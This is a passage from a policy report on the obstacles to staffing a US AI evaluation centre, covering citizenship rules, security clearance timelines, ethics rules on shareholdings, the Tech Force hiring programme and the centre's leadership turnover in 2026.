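| Citizenship | Executive Order 11935 and yearly spending laws | Every employee | None for citizens, usually years for immigrants |
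| Background investigation | OPM's suitability rules | Every employee | Two to three months on average, though many people start work sooner |
| Security clearance | Executive Order 12968 | Staff who need classified information | Three to five months in most cases, sometimes over a year |
| Conflict-of-interest review | Federal criminal law and ethics regulations | Every employee, but mainly those with shares in AI companies | Form due within 30 days of starting |

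### Citizenship

Executive Order 11935, issued in 1976, limits the competitive service to US citizens and US nationals, a small group mostly from American Samoa. OPM can approve an exception when an agency can't find a qualified citizen. The order doesn't cover the excepted service, but Congress's annual spending laws forbid agencies to pay most non-citizens for work in the continental United States. The exceptions include permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, so an agency could hire some of them into excepted-service jobs. However, NIST requires citizenship for all jobs at CAISI.

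Opening those jobs to permanent residents would add few recent graduates. In CSET's survey, 28% of the non-citizens working in the United States were permanent residents, and the other 72% held temporary visas. Among 100 AI PhDs like the respondents, about 30 would be non-citizens working in the country, and about eight of those would be permanent residents. If they were as open to working in government as non-citizens in general (about 23%), the change would add about two people.

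The barrier weakens over a career. In the same survey, 74% of the non-citizens planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once they were eligible, and most of the foreign-born respondents had not yet lived in the country long enough to become citizens. But they have to stay until they qualify, and 60% of the non-citizens working in the United States reported significant difficulties with its immigration system. More than three-quarters of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave.

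Even if an agency dropped its citizenship requirement, it could assign non-citizens only to unclassified work, with rare exceptions. Executive Order 12968 restricts clearances to citizens, though it lets agencies give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to particular information.

### The background investigation

OPM's rules require agencies to check that new employees are suitable for federal work, with deeper checks for jobs in which a dishonest employee could do more damage. Under NIST's advertisements for a biology post and a Frontier Assessment post at CAISI, recruits could face random drug tests after joining, and most men had to have registered for the military draft. Neither advertisement listed a security clearance as a condition, but NIST could still request one for an employee whose work later required it.

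Most recruits can start work before their background investigation ends. An agency can make a "preliminary determination", which lets someone start early if her forms, fingerprints and a few quick record checks raise no concerns. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80% of people going through vetting can start this way. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting across the government, published the report and warns that the figure is rough, because only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

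Vetting may therefore add only a few weeks to hiring for a CAISSI engineer who handles no classified material. Candidates who have heard that government hiring takes a year may not know this.

### A clearance, step by step

The agency first decides whether the job needs access to Secret information, whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, or Top Secret information, whose disclosure could do "exceptionally grave" damage. It then sends the candidate a long questionnaire about where she has lived, worked and studied over the past ten years, and about her relatives, debts, arrests, foreign travel, close foreign contacts and drug use. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that investigators sent back 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026 because of problems such as incomplete forms or missing fingerprints,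 and that fixing each one took 12.5 days on average.

The government then investigates the candidate's background. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Its staff check the candidate's answers against court, police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the candidate and people who know her.

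The investigators don't decide the outcome. In most civilian agencies, the employing agency's own security staff do, in a step known as adjudication. They apply thirteen national guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017, and weigh the good and bad in a person's record as a whole. Three of the guidelines matter especially to AI researchers:

- **Foreign influence.** Relatives, friends or business partners abroad count against a candidate if another government could use them to put pressure on her. Adjudicators consider which country they live in and how close the ties are.
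- **Foreign preference.** This covers acts that suggest loyalty to another country over the United States. Holding a second citizenship is not disqualifying in itself, but hiding it may be.
- **Drug involvement.** By law, an agency can't clear a person who currently uses controlled drugs unlawfully. Past use is a matter of judgement. The Director of National Intelligence told agencies in 2021 that earlier marijuana use was relevant but not decisive.

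Foreign ties are common in this field. Of the PhDs Aiken and colleagues surveyed, 48% were born outside the United States, most often in China or India. Since 52% were born in the country and 58% were citizens, at least 6% were citizens born abroad. Many others will have foreign spouses, classmates and co-authors. These ties rarely rule someone out, but investigators may need extra time to check them.

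While a full clearance is pending, the agency may grant an interim one. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, interim clearances can save months, but agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance of a refusal later. LawAI adds that security staff need to know their leaders will back them if they grant one. Security staff can work much faster when a case is a priority, and political appointees have sometimes received clearances within days.

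If the agency intends to refuse a full clearance, Executive Order 12968 entitles the candidate to a written explanation and to most of the documents behind the decision. She can reply, bring a lawyer at her own expense and appeal to a panel of at least three people. She generally can't appeal the refusal of an interim clearance. Courts seldom question the substance of a clearance decision. An engineer with a standing offer from a company has little reason to spend months on an appeal, unlike an employee whose career depends on her clearance.

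### How long clearances take

The table gives the most recent averages, in days. "High risk" includes Top Secret clearances and "moderate risk" includes Secret ones, but the council's investigation and preliminary-determination figures also cover sensitive jobs without access to classified information. The last row covers employees of defence contractors and comes from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for workers with clearances.

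| Stage | Moderate risk or Secret | High risk or Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary determination, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |
| Investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Whole process for contractors, all cases, mid-2026 | 197 | 243 |

The two rows for the whole process differ so much partly because, for two decades, the government's reported averages covered only the fastest 90% of cases. If nine cases take 100 days each and a tenth takes 600, the fastest 90% average 100 days but all ten average 150. Foreign ties make a slow case more likely, but a candidate doesn't know in advance whether hers will be one. The council began reporting investigation times for all cases in the spring of 2026.

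Contractors also go through a different process, in which DCSA usually both investigates and decides. Its adjudicators took 126 of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, longer than its investigators did, so faster investigations alone would still leave a long wait for a decision.

Waits for new Top Secret clearances have become shorter. In early 2025 the fastest 90% took 206 days on average, 92 days over the goal, according to GAO's Alissa Czyz (2026) in *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to Congress. A year later the average had fallen to 148 days, still almost double the council's new target of 75 days.

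Older figures on clearance times are less reliable. GAO examined data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the statistics on timing were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that understated the wait, which the agencies corrected for data from the 2025 financial year onwards. Czyz told Congress that Top Secret clearances had been getting slower since 2022, but the correction may account for some of the apparent slowdown. It can't account for the fall in waiting times since 2025, because both figures in that comparison came after the change.

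The backlog may soon make clearances slower again. DCSA had about 259,000 unfinished investigations in late 2024 and 101,000 in early 2026. By June the backlog had risen to 121,000 according to the council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to its supplement, which doesn't explain the difference. Both documents attribute the rise to a surge in new requests and follow-up work on current employees, and both predict slower investigations as a result.

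### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 has changed

The council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of vetting, in 2018, when the backlog stood at about 725,000 cases. The reform reduces five levels of investigation to three, so that similar jobs get similar checks. It also replaces the repeat investigations that cleared staff underwent every few years. Computers now search criminal, financial and other records continuously and alert security staff to possible problems. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering nearly all of the repeat investigations.

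New recruits have gained less so far. By mid-2026, 39 of 68 agencies let software adjudicate simple cases, and applicants could check their status online. A simpler questionnaire exists, but by the end of June DCSA had collected only about 300, as updates from people who already had positions of trust. The reform depends on a new computer system that the Defense Department expected to finish in 2019 and now hopes to complete in 2027. Czyz put the cost at $2.4 billion through 2024, including the upkeep of older systems, with another $2.2 billion by 2031. The council has moved the end date for the whole reform from 2026 to 2028.

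DCSA is also trying AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a DCSA official described using it to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Average investigation times don't yet show a drop from months to hours. In the quarter when the article appeared, a high-risk investigation still took 82 days.

GAO surveyed 626 contractors in 2024 and estimated that 45% had seen preliminary determinations or interim clearances arrive faster. But 52% found it hard to get information about an investigation in progress, and a candidate who hears nothing for two months can't tell a normal delay from a problem with her case.

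People who already have a clearance avoid most of this wait. When someone changes jobs within the Defense Department, the new office can accept their existing vetting in about two days. An AI testing centre can therefore fill classified posts much faster with people from other agencies or defence contractors than with engineers from AI companies, who may know the newest models better.

### Canada's overhaul

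Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, has a slower clearance process, and its 2026 recruitment changes mostly save time at other stages of hiring. *Spy agency overhauls hiring as security clearances slow recruitment* (Wilson, 2026), which draws on internal emails obtained by CBC News, reports that clearance alone can take 12 to 18 months. Applicants must take a polygraph test, and investigators verify ten years of addresses and activities. Stephanie Carvin, a former CSIS analyst, said that an employee can leave with two weeks' notice but that finding a replacement can take one to two years.

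As of March 2026, CSIS filled 85% of its posts from inside the service. It has since set up a team to recruit outsiders and told managers to consider them seriously for some skilled jobs. Candidates will be able to apply directly to the region where they want to work, and training will be shorter. CSIS also plans to pay outside firms to do some of the screening and psychological assessments, the only one of these changes that might shorten vetting.

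The comparison with CAISSI is loose, because CSIS is a spy agency and all its staff need a high clearance. CSIS completes the clearance before it sends an offer letter, so a candidate may wait a year without knowing whether she has a job. By contrast, the 250 people waiting to join the US cybersecurity agency CISA in September 2026 had tentative offers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Canada also requires security screening of every federal employee before the first day, whereas most American recruits can start after a preliminary determination. Wilson reports no results from the overhaul yet.

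### Do candidates give up?

Vetting certainly drives some candidates away, but the evidence is mostly testimony. The council states that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work because of vetting, but gives no number. In February 2026 Representative Kweisi Mfume complained that the best engineers spend "months, if not years, sometimes in limbo", according to New Kerala's *US Security Clearance Crisis*. Neither he nor the council was speaking specifically about AI evaluators.

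The best available number is indirect and comes from the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which brought graduates into government until 2025 by choosing finalists whom agencies could then hire. LawAI reports that, over the programme's last ten years, half of the finalists on average never got a federal job. LawAI thinks long hiring times may have led some of them to look elsewhere, but agencies also had to pay an $8,000 fee for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably never received an offer. The programme also covered many fields, and the delays were in hiring as a whole, not only in clearances.

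CISA's queue doesn't settle the question either, because the count of 250 people still waiting leaves out anyone who had already dropped out. DiMolfetta reported that the agency was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff as it rebuilt its workforce, so some of the 250 may have waited longer than others for reasons unrelated to vetting.

DCSA plans to survey people about their experience of vetting, but it won't start collecting answers until December 2027. The survey may also miss people who never applied because they expected a long wait or didn't want to tell the government about their past. They have some reason to worry about who might see what they disclose, since in 2015 hackers broke into OPM's systems and compromised vetting files and other sensitive records on more than 22 million people.

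A long wait may leave an agency with weaker recruits even when it fills all its posts, so who withdraws may matter more than how many do. An applicant with no other offer can wait six months, but one with offers from three companies has to turn them down for a job she may not get, and each month of delay gives her another chance to change her mind.

### Shares and outside pay

An AI company can't top up the salary of an employee who goes to work for the government. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone outside government to pay federal employees for their official work, and it forbids employees to accept such pay. The law exempts pensions and some other benefit plans that a former employer already ran. The ban rules out the simplest way to close the pay gap, because an evaluator paid partly by OpenAI could hardly judge OpenAI's models impartially.

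Section 208 bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or any company with which they are discussing a job. Diversified funds are exempt, and so are small holdings in listed companies. For a matter involving a particular company, the limit on those holdings has been $15,000 for many years.

These rules barely affect a university biologist with an index fund. But the mid-career engineer from the pay comparison has 1,800 vested shares worth $200 each, or $360,000 in total, which is 24 times the exemption. If a poor test result cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $36,000, so other developers would have good reason to distrust her work, however honest she was.

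She has three ways to comply. She can stay away from matters that affect the company, which would exclude her from more than testing its models, because comparing its model with a rival's or setting a standard for every developer could also affect the company's value. She can ask the agency for a waiver, but it may grant one only if her interest is too small to influence her work, which would be difficult to argue for a sum close to two years' salary. Her third option is to sell her stake.

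If the government requires her to sell her shares, she can postpone the tax on her gain, provided the Office of Government Ethics gives her a "certificate of divestiture" before the sale and she puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or a diversified fund within 60 days. Suppose her shares were worth $90 on average when they vested. She has already paid income tax on that value, so her gain is $110 a share, or $198,000. At a tax rate of 20%, she would owe $39,600. With the certificate, she can invest the full $360,000 and pay that tax only when she sells the new investment.

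The certificate doesn't compensate her for any gains she misses by selling the shares. If the price doubled while she worked for the government, she would miss a gain of $360,000, less whatever the fund earned. The certificate also doesn't help with unvested shares. If her company is unlisted, she may have no buyer, and the exemption for small holdings doesn't apply.

Even after she sells her shares, ethics regulations normally keep a new employee off matters in which her former employer is a party until a year after she left it, unless an ethics official decides that the government needs her. At a centre that has agreements with five large American developers, an engineer from one of them could at first test only the other four companies' models. If she starts discussing a job with a developer towards the end of a short posting, the law also requires her to stop work on its models. She could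 spend much of a two-year term unable to do some of the work the centre hired her to do.

Taking unpaid leave might let an engineer keep her unvested shares, but it makes the conflict of interest worse. OPM's Tech Force programme expects people from partner companies to take leave or resign and to keep their share grants, although each company decides whether vesting stops in the meantime. LawAI warns that ethics officials may have to review conflicts one at a time, and that their decision can change when a person changes project. It thinks this uncertainty will matter most to senior managers, who have the most at stake. Much of Tech Force's work is modernising government computer systems, where a grant of AI shares may do little harm. An ethics official would find the same grant much harder to approve for someone who tests the company's models.

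### From 100 AI PhDs to a first day at work

The table follows 100 AI PhDs who resemble CSET's sample. The first three rows come from the survey. The others show what would happen if all 18 remaining people applied and received offers, and 8% of those still waiting withdrew each month. The 8% is invented because no agency has published a real rate. After *m* months, the share still waiting would be 0.92^*m*.

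| Stage | People left | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI PhDs | 100 | Starting group |
| US citizens | 58 | Share in the survey by Aiken and colleagues |
| Open to a government job | 18 | 31%, the rate for the whole sample |
| Start after a preliminary determination (24 days) | 17 | Assumed withdrawals |
| Start after a Top Secret clearance (148 days) | 12 | Assumed withdrawals |
| Start after 13 months, as one CISA recruit did | 6 | Assumed withdrawals |

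Citizens are more open to government work than the sample as a whole. At their rate of 37%, 21 people would be open to it, and the last three rows would be 20, 14 and 7. But the sample may contain too many citizens, since many computing doctorates go to students on temporary visas. If the group had 40 citizens, only 15 would be open to government work, even at the higher rate.

Lack of interest cuts the pool most. Between 37 and 40 of the 58 citizens would not consider working in government. The citizenship rule excludes 42 people, but only about ten of them would have been interested. On these assumptions, a five-month wait for clearance loses six people, and a 13-month wait loses twelve. For classified work, an agency could therefore lose more willing recruits to a very slow clearance than to the citizenship rule.

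Applying the table to the roughly 3,500 graduates on CSET's original list would leave a small pool of about 210 people even after a 13-month wait, or about 590 after a preliminary determination. Both numbers depend on the survey's 31%, which is probably too high if people interested in public service were more likely to answer. They also include graduates with the wrong skills and don't account for ethics rules, because nobody has counted how many AI PhDs own shares in the companies that CAISI tests.

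### The case for the checks, and for loosening them

There are good reasons to investigate evaluators before they handle the most sensitive material. They work with unreleased models from competing companies, sometimes without safeguards, and evaluators with clearances can combine what they learn with intelligence about real threats. One dishonest employee could give a hostile government a method for making a model attack computer networks, or tell a foreign developer how its American rivals' systems perform. Companies might also stop sharing their models with a testing centre after a single leak, and the centre depends on that access.

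They are weaker reasons to delay a recruit's start on unclassified work. An employee who starts that work after a preliminary determination sees no classified information, and the agency can still dismiss her if the investigation finds something serious. Continuous vetting also makes an early start safer, because the government no longer relies on a single investigation for years. But when GAO asked 45 agencies about the reform in 2024, 51% said it had improved their ability to manage risk while bringing in new staff, 27% had seen no change and 9% said their ability had got somewhat worse. Record checks would also miss a new employee who copied files but had never broken the law before.

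Interim clearances carry more risk because their holders see classified information before their vetting is finished. LawAI suggests that agencies overestimate this risk, which is plausible but untested. Testing it would require data on how many people with interim clearances later fail the full process, and how many of those had done any harm.

The citizenship rule is the bluntest hurdle because it treats a permanent resident who has lived in California for ten years the same as someone who has just arrived. Frontier AI companies can employ either. For unclassified research on test methods, investigating each applicant would give the government better information than checking citizenship. The case for requiring citizenship is stronger for classified work, because the government has more leverage over its own citizens and foreign states usually have less leverage over them.

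Ethics rules on share ownership are the hardest to relax without damaging the work. A faster clearance investigation can be just as thorough, but an evaluator who owns $360,000 of a developer's stock has the same conflict of interest however quickly an official reviews it. The government could still tell candidates, before they resign from their current jobs, what they would have to sell, which projects they would have to avoid and for how long. That would cost little and not weaken the rules.

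## How has recent US federal hiring gone?

Recent federal hiring programmes had many more applicants than jobs, but agencies took months to put the successful applicants to work. Most of the jobs involve modernising the government's own computer systems, not overseeing AI. CAISI ran a separate recruitment drive in early 2026. The Commerce Department dropped the centre's incoming director in April and lost his replacement three months later, and by the end of September none of the centre's teams was hiring.

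### The AI Talent Surge and the Presidential Management Fellows

The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, a drive to bring AI specialists into federal agencies, hired around 250 people in the year from October 2023, according to LawAI. At most a few dozen new AI PhDs go straight from American universities into government each year, so most of the 250 must have been more experienced or had no doctorate in AI. Applicants don't seem to have been scarce, since thousands applied to DHS's AI Corps at about the same time. But nobody appears to have published how many offers agencies made, so it's unclear whether hiring was limited by the number of jobs available or the number of people willing to take them.

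Half of the finalists in the Presidential Management Fellows programme never got a federal job, which is clearer evidence that agencies can be what limits hiring. OPM chose 825 finalists in 2024, so at that rate about 410 of them would not have found a post. Finalists had wanted federal jobs enough to apply, so low interest in government can't explain much of the loss. Agencies had to fund both the fellows' salaries and OPM's fee. Some finalists may still have turned down offers because of the pay or the wait.

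The US Digital Corps, a smaller programme for early-career technologists, avoided this problem. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings, purchasing and technology services for other agencies, employed the fellows itself and lent them to agencies after asking both sides for their preferences. The programme's 2024 class had 70 people.

### The job cuts of 2025

More than 386,000 federal employees left their jobs between January 2025, when President Trump took office, and March 2026. Agencies hired about 123,000 people in the same period, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). The share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9% in a year.

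The best figure for technical staff comes from OPM's workforce data, which showed a loss of more than 16,500 people in IT roles by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports a loss of almost 20,000 technology employees, perhaps because it uses a broader definition. Most of them probably ran or built government computer systems, and neither figure shows how many worked on AI.

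The administration also broke up teams that had brought technologists into government. In March 2025, it closed 18F, a GSA unit that helped other agencies with digital services, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). It turned another such team, the US Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, and that its acting director planned to hire 300.

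The cuts left many experienced technologists looking for work, which should have made recruitment easier. Many of the federal employees who lost their jobs in 2025 were still searching in May 2026. But agencies also lost many of the staff who process job applications, and anyone thinking of leaving a company for the government could see how quickly a federal job might end.

### Tech Force, month by month

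OPM launched Tech Force on 15 December 2025 to place 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. It offered them $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Most were to join at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the General Schedule, whereas the Digital Corps had started its fellows at GS-9, which paid $86,000 in Washington. Tech Force is therefore the closest thing to a recent test of much higher federal pay for junior technologists.

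The programme uses pooled hiring, in which many agencies recruit from one list of candidates. OPM advertised the jobs, screened the applicants and sent agencies lists of those who passed, and the agencies decided whom to hire. The posts fall under Schedule A, so agencies can skip the usual scoring and ranking. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first cohort in place by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2025). LawAI describes a slower plan, with a pilot group in the spring and the full 1,000 by September.

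In January OPM extended the Tech Force application deadline by more than two weeks because of "tremendous interest", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Applicants then faced a technical test, a résumé review and an interview. OPM sent agencies its first two lists of candidates in March and a third in April, FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reports. The three lists contained 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and 163 others, including product managers.

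The table shows the stages of the programme, from first interest to people at work. "Hired" means that an agency had chosen someone, whether or not they had started yet.

| Time | Stage | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Expressed interest | 35,000 |
| By March 2026 | Applied | Just under 10,000 |
| Mid-April 2026 | On OPM's lists for agencies | Just over 700 |
| Late May 2026 | Hired | 180–200 |
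| Late May 2026 | Started work | About 10 |
| June 2026 | Started work | About 60 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Started work | About 500 |

In late May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 people to have started by June and 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. Far fewer had started by June. *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026) reports that the programme had reached 500 by mid-November, when Kupor told a conference it was "going really well" and OPM insisted it would reach 1,000.

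OPM could plausibly reach the 1,000 hires it promised, but not soon. About 440 people started between June and mid-November, or nearly 90 a month. At that rate the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year after Kupor's original date. By then the first fellows would have about a year of their terms left. OPM also plans separate recruitment tracks for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), which could speed up hiring.

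Even 1,000 new hires would replace only about 6% of the IT staff the government had lost by May 2026, and they would have much less experience with government systems than the people who left.

### Why recruits took so long to start

The first Tech Force fellow started work at OPM in early May, about three months after applications closed. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI, so the faster procedure saved little time even for the first fellow hired. Kupor, a former venture capitalist, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process".

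Part of the delay came from personnel offices that didn't know the new procedure. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies weren't used to hiring from central lists and were confused about which rules applied. For example, laid-off federal employees normally get priority for vacancies they are qualified to fill, but not for Tech Force jobs. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to overhaul its hiring process first and had only just reached background checks in late May. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, said agencies' personnel offices were balancing Tech Force against other work, and he didn't blame OPM.

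Money was another possible cause. OPM runs the programme, but agencies pay the fellows from their own budgets, and LawAI warned at the start that this could delay hiring. At an average of $175,000 each, 1,000 fellows would cost $175 million a year in salaries alone. In a memo on hiring from shared lists, OPM later named "funding confirmation" among the obstacles to quick selections, along with finding interviewers, starting security checks and onboarding recruits. Sidle told FedScoop he would hire 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could. At the bottom of the pay range, that would add $7.5 million to $15 million a year to HUD's salary bill.

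Some managers blamed veterans' preference. Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the federal programme that sets security standards for cloud services. He wrote on LinkedIn that Tech Force would not let his team consider other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans. He wanted people from industry who had worked on cloud services. GSA put him on leave for remarks that it said disparaged veterans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026). MeriTalk reported that he was due back about a month later, on 27 August.

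Waterman's complaint is more about whom managers can hire than how many. Every veteran on the lists had passed OPM's technical test, and managers who made them offers could fill posts as fast as before. But they might have to pass over someone with more relevant experience, and managers who refused to do that would leave posts empty. Jenny Mattingley, a former White House budget office official now at the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies have some freedom in how they apply the preference. She thought the loss of personnel staff was probably slowing hiring too. CAISI shouldn't have had Waterman's problem, because NIST filled its technical posts through direct hire, which doesn't give veterans preference.

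Pooled hiring can work on a larger scale. The Biden administration used it with seven agencies to hire roughly 5,000 people for infrastructure work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. However, the Federation describes the method's record as uneven. The infrastructure agencies also weren't trying to recover from deep staff cuts while they hired.

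### Did higher pay help?

Tech Force had about ten applicants for each planned job, so its pay was high enough to attract a large pool, though pay may not have been the reason people applied. In July 2026, the Pentagon closed applications for a cyber apprenticeship early after more than 15,000 people had applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Across the whole government, the Federation counts over 22 million applications in a typical year for about 350,000 hires, or 63 per hire. Many of those are probably repeat applications from the same people, so the comparison with Tech Force is rough, but agencies do attract applicants without paying $150,000.

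By mid-April, only about one in fourteen Tech Force applicants was on a list from which agencies could hire, although OPM was still preparing more lists. Officials who hired from these lists were pleased. Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, said he had already recruited over 100 people from what was probably the strongest group of technologists the government had ever put together. But a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience and skills usual at GS-14. A graduate a year out of college can now earn as much as a colleague who took fifteen years to reach the same grade, and the same person questioned how the high salaries would affect morale on the teams the fellows joined.

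The programme is also trying to recruit managers from its partner companies. These managers can keep their unvested shares, which removes much of the financial loss that deters experienced engineers. In late May, about 15 managers were in the pipeline, and three or four of them were completing the final steps before starting work. That is a small number from about 40 companies, but OPM wanted only a few managers and still had to find an agency for each one. Without knowing how many people OPM asked, nobody can tell whether keeping the shares made much difference.

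The same gap in the data makes it hard to interpret the main programme. OPM has published counts of applicants, candidates and hires, but apparently not of offers or refusals. By late May, agencies had hired about 200 of just over 700 candidates. If they had made 210 offers and ten people had refused, the problem would be too few jobs, and higher pay would have added almost nobody. If they had made 600 offers and 400 people had refused, the likely cause would be pay or delay.

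The reported delays suggest the first case is closer to the truth, at least for junior engineers. Officials complained about funding, personnel offices and onboarding, but hardly ever about candidates turning them down. However, officials notice delays in their own offices more easily than they notice people who quietly take another job.

### What Tech Force engineers work on

Tech Force has done little to staff AI oversight. When OPM launched the programme, it said the government needed technical talent "to lead in technology modernization". The programme's website lists projects such as deploying AI in agencies, building applications and updating databases. LawAI notes that the list omits evaluating AI models, though it thinks this work would suit the programme and help attract strong candidates.

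The jobs officials have described are similar. Fellows at HUD will work on modernisation across the department, and those at OPM will look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. OPM's "War Force", a track for the Pentagon, seeks engineers to install and maintain AI and data systems for military units. These engineers may become good at using AI without learning to test whether a new model can design a pathogen or hide its abilities from a tester.

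An agency that uses AI well could still regulate it better, because its staff would understand how systems fail in practice. Some fellows may also move to an oversight body after their two years. But Tech Force's 500 engineers are evidence of how the government hires technologists in general, and CAISI needs a much smaller, more specialised group.

### CAISSI's recruitment drive

CAISI began recruiting four days after OPM launched Tech Force. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, released on 19 December 2025, said the centre would work with a wide range of AI experts over the coming months as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profit organisations. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in hacking and biological security, structural biologists and people who knew how to measure AI systems reliably. Anyone interested could fill in a short form.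 CAISI advertised specific jobs in early 2026, with salaries that were high for the government but low for the AI industry.

The hiring had stopped by the end of September, and NIST gave no reason. The centre may have filled every post, run out of money, or been waiting for a new director before taking on more staff. NIST last updated its careers page on 30 September, the day after Trump's order on "super intelligence" and the last day of the federal budget year, when agencies may not know how much they can spend next.

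It is hard to tell how many people work there. ABC News reported in November that the "tiny" centre receives $10 million a year and had lost staff, but gave no staff numbers. If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and office costs, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. If the centre also ran 20 evaluations a year at the $150,000 each assumed earlier, it could afford only 28 people.

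A budget this small limits recruitment however attractive the job is. Raising the pay of 28 engineers by $50,000 each would cost $1.4 million, enough to employ five or six more people. Delay also matters less if the centre has few posts to fill. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

### Three heads in four months

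In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. While Burns was still completing the steps to join, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership". ABC News instead reports that the government hired a director and fired him within days.

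The official account doesn't mention Anthropic, but many observers would suspect that Burns's work for the company was the reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Other parts of the government were less hostile, and Mitchell notes that the NSA was reportedly using one of Anthropic's models at the time. A conflict of interest is another possible explanation. Ethics rules would normally have kept Burns away from matters involving Anthropic for a year after he left the company, which would have been awkward for the head of a centre that tests its models. No public evidence shows that either explanation is correct.

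Fall resigned in July, after three months. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also became acting head of the centre. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. By early November it still had not filled the post.

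Burns had accepted the job before the department changed its mind, so pay and clearances don't explain what happened. His case may still affect recruitment, because people who have built frontier models have mostly worked for a handful of companies. If a dispute between the administration and one of those companies can end an appointment, its former staff have good reason to hesitate before taking a government job. An engineer three levels down is safer than a director, since NIST hires her through an ordinary application and the Commerce Secretary probably never sees her name, but she would still work under whoever the Secretary picks.

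### Who is in charge?

Someone who joined CAISI in the spring of 2026 would have struggled to know who would be setting their priorities by the autumn. NIST's careers page still described the centre as a research unit reporting directly to the NIST director. But around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters' summary of a report in The Information. Under the plan reported in October, three of the centre's senior officials would answer to them.

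Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force that month to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. The force has no budget or legal authority of its own, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its four leaders include Kupor, who is responsible for Tech Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who became the administration's "AI czar".

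A White House official told The Information that the centre needed to move closer to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others told ABC News that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which would help it recruit. Critics replied that the White House might change or suppress findings that embarrassed technology companies. A researcher who joined to do independent science would probably care more about that risk than about the prominence.

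### Does political risk put people off?

The risk that a job will end or change for political reasons should deter experienced engineers more than new graduates, because they have more to lose. The mid-career engineer in the earlier pay comparison forfeits $600,000 of unvested shares when she resigns from her company. That loss works out to $25,000 per month of government service if she stays for two years, but $50,000 if a reorganisation ends her job after one. Her next employer might offer her new shares, but she can't count on that when she resigns. NIST's trial year adds to the risk.

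The 2025 survey of young biomedical scientists is indirect evidence that political upheaval changes career plans. Applicants for career federal jobs now also face questions about how they would advance the president's executive orders. FedScoop reports that federal workers have challenged these questions in court as a "loyalty test" that discourages some people from applying.

But nearly 10,000 people applied to Tech Force within about a year of the largest job cuts, and 15,000 applied for the Pentagon's apprenticeship. Many junior technologists were evidently willing to take the risk. They may have had fewer other offers than a frontier AI researcher, and a two-year post is less risky for someone who never expected to stay. Both programmes are therefore weak evidence of whether the few hundred people who could lead an evaluation of a new model would apply.

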